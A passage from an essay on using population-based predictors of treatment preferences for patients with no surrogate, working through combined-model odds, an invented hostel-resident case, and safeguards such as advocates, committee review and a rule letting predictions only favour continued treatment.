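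Sharadin discusses a patient for whom a search would probably find nothing. Mr T is an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He cannot swallow or speak, and has no family or friends. Without a feeding tube and a breathing tube in his neck he will probably die within weeks, and even with them he will die within six months. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether they should conclude that Mr T would want the tubes. The doctor also mentions a survey in which 78.9% of patients would want such data considered in decisions about them. That supports considering the data, but it doesn't show that patients would want the data to determine their treatment.

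Sharadin assumes that population-based predictors are sometimes justified and asks what information they should use. He would exclude some correlations even if they improved accuracy. For example, victims of long-term domestic abuse might be less likely to want palliative care because they had come to believe they deserved to suffer. He thinks a hospital shouldn't withhold this care on the basis of that false belief. The example is especially relevant to people who have no surrogate because they fled an abusive family.

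Reasonable models may also disagree about Mr T. Sharadin suggests giving them equal weight and treating each output as an independent piece of evidence. Suppose one model gives an 80% chance that he would refuse the tubes, another gives 40%, and without either model the doctors would have put it at 50%. The odds of refusal are then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.7,$$

which is a probability of 73%. A simple average of the two models gives 60%. If the hospital's threshold for withholding treatment is 67%, the method of combining the models decides whether Mr T gets the tubes.

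Treating the outputs as independent is also risky if the models were trained on the same survey. If both gave 80%, Sharadin's method would raise the estimate to 94%, even though both models might have the same error. Averaging would keep the estimate at 80%, which seems safer unless the models were trained on different data.

### Why it may be most dangerous here

Emily Moin, the intensive care doctor, expects that hospitals would want to use a predictor for patients who have no surrogate. She told Belanger that nobody can ever establish the ground truth for them, so nobody could measure the model's performance or bias. She thinks these patients would be the most vulnerable to harm from its mistakes.

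The records of patients who have no surrogate may contain very little. *Jewish Values in Medical Decision-making for Unrepresented Patients* points out that staff sometimes don't even know the patient's name, which happens often when the patient is homeless. A personalised predictor then has no personal data to use, and a population-based one has only what staff can see or guess, such as sex and approximate age.

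The survey answers used to make the prediction would also come mostly from people unlike these patients. Surveys that recruit people at home miss homeless people, and the preferences of small groups are hard to predict anyway. Having a family can itself affect what someone wants. Robert Truog, a bioethicist, told Belanger that his own choice about resuscitation might depend on what his children thought. A model trained mostly on parents' answers cannot predict whether a man with no children would refuse treatment sooner, because nobody is waiting for him to come home, or later, because he isn't worried about being a burden to anyone.

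Moin is right that nobody can find out afterwards what an unrepresented patient wanted. But most people who will become unrepresented can still answer questions today, so researchers could interview them in shelters, care homes and clinics, and test the model on their answers. Researchers could also ask each person whom they trust and what they would want, and put the answers in that person's medical record. Anyone who named a willing friend would no longer be at risk of having no surrogate. Collecting the data for a good predictor for this group would therefore make the predictor unnecessary for many of the people who took part.

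### An invented patient with sparse records

Mr D is about 70 and lives in a hostel. He has been on a ventilator for a week after severe pneumonia, and a lack of oxygen has damaged his brain. He might recover enough to talk, but would probably need care for the rest of his life. Staff find no relatives and no phone. His medical record consists of three emergency visits in six years, and he left against medical advice on two of them.

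A predictor starts from survey answers by men of his age who live alone, 58% of whom would refuse a ventilator in this situation. It then adjusts for his having once left hospital against advice. In its training data, people who would refuse ventilators were 1.7 times as likely as others to have done so. His odds of refusing rise from $0.58/0.42 \approx 1.4$ to about 2.35, a probability of 70%. This is above the hospital's threshold of 67%, so the predictor's advice is to stop.

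In fact Mr D left hospital early because his hostel gives away any bed that is empty overnight. Among hostel residents, people who would want a ventilator leave early as often as people who would refuse one. His early departures are therefore not evidence of whether he would want a ventilator, and the estimate should have stayed at 58%, below the threshold.

The doctor sees a figure of 70% with a note that the patient has a history of declining care, which looks like a sensible reason. The night worker at the hostel could have quickly explained that history, but she has no legal standing and doesn't know that a prediction exists. If the doctor stops the ventilator, nobody will dispute the decision afterwards.

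The developer contributed to the mistake by training the model on too few people like Mr D, the hospital by choosing the threshold, and the doctor by accepting the note without finding out why Mr D had left. Each could explain what they did if asked, but Mr D has no relative to ask them, complain to the board or look for a lawyer. Even if people are answerable in principle, they may never have to answer for the mistake, whereas in Mrs K's case the difficulty was working out who should answer to her son.

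A doctor deciding alone could make the same mistake from the same three records, and nobody would question her either, so the case does not show that a predictor is worse than current practice. But the predictor would repeat the mistake for every hostel resident who had left early to keep a bed.

### Which safeguards would help

An independent advocate would be the closest substitute for a relative. He could ring the hostel, ask the doctor what the 70% is based on and complain if the answer was poor. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 already requires the health service to instruct such an advocate before serious treatment decisions if there is nobody else suitable to consult, except in an emergency. The outsiders in Florida and Texas are less like advocates, since they authorise the decision instead of challenging it. An advocate won't have known the patient, so he needs enough time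 to look for people who did.

Committee review brings in more points of view. Pope and colleagues recommend three to five members, none of them from the treating team, including a physician, a nurse and someone who is neither. They also want a second medical opinion, and suggest asking one member to argue for limiting treatment and another for continuing it. If the committee used a predictor, it could ask a third member to argue that the prediction was wrong. But most members would probably work for the hospital, which is why Pope and colleagues also want someone from the community. A committee also can't meet in time for every decision, whereas an advocate might still have time to make a few phone calls.

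Earp and colleagues would generally treat the output as one source of evidence among others, but for Mr D there may be no other evidence. A committee that had only the 70% figure would either ignore it or, in effect, base the decision on it alone. The rule protects him only if someone is required to look for other evidence first and the committee can see how much of the prediction comes from his own records.

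A stricter rule would let a prediction count only in favour of continued treatment. This would change nothing at a hospital that already treats every unrepresented patient until a surrogate is found, but it would matter at one where a committee sometimes decides to stop treatment.

Suppose a committee considers 200 patients on ventilators, of whom 110 would refuse ventilation and 90 would want to continue. Without a predictor, the committee stops ventilation for 80 patients, 20 of them wrongly, and continues it for 120, 50 of them wrongly. A predictor is correct for 70% of patients, regardless of what they would want or what the committee decides. The last two columns count an undertreatment error as two or four times as harmful as an overtreatment error.

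| Rule | Undertreatment errors | Overtreatment errors | Harm at 2:1 | Harm at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee decides alone | 20 | 50 | 90 | 130 |
| A prediction can prevent stopping but cannot justify it | 6 | 68 | 80 | 92 |
| The hospital always follows the prediction | 27 | 33 | 87 | 141 |

The one-way rule does the least harm at both ratios because it saves 14 people who wanted to live. It also keeps 18 people on ventilators they would have refused, in addition to the 50 whom the committee had already misjudged. If both errors were equally bad, the rule would do the most harm of the three, with 74 units compared with 70 for the committee alone and 60 for always following the prediction. Most unrepresented patients are already overtreated, and the rule does nothing to correct this mistake, which seems to be the more common one.

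A prediction of refusal could still help these patients if it prompted staff to search for evidence of their wishes, instead of deciding their treatment. Among the 120 people whose ventilators the committee would continue, the predictor would flag 56 as likely to refuse, 35 of them correctly. Staff could start with those 56 and look for a former neighbour, a priest or an old clinic note that could show what the patient wanted. If they found good evidence of a refusal, the committee could stop treatment on that basis. Otherwise the ventilator would stay on, and some of the 35 would spend weeks or months on a machine they would have refused.
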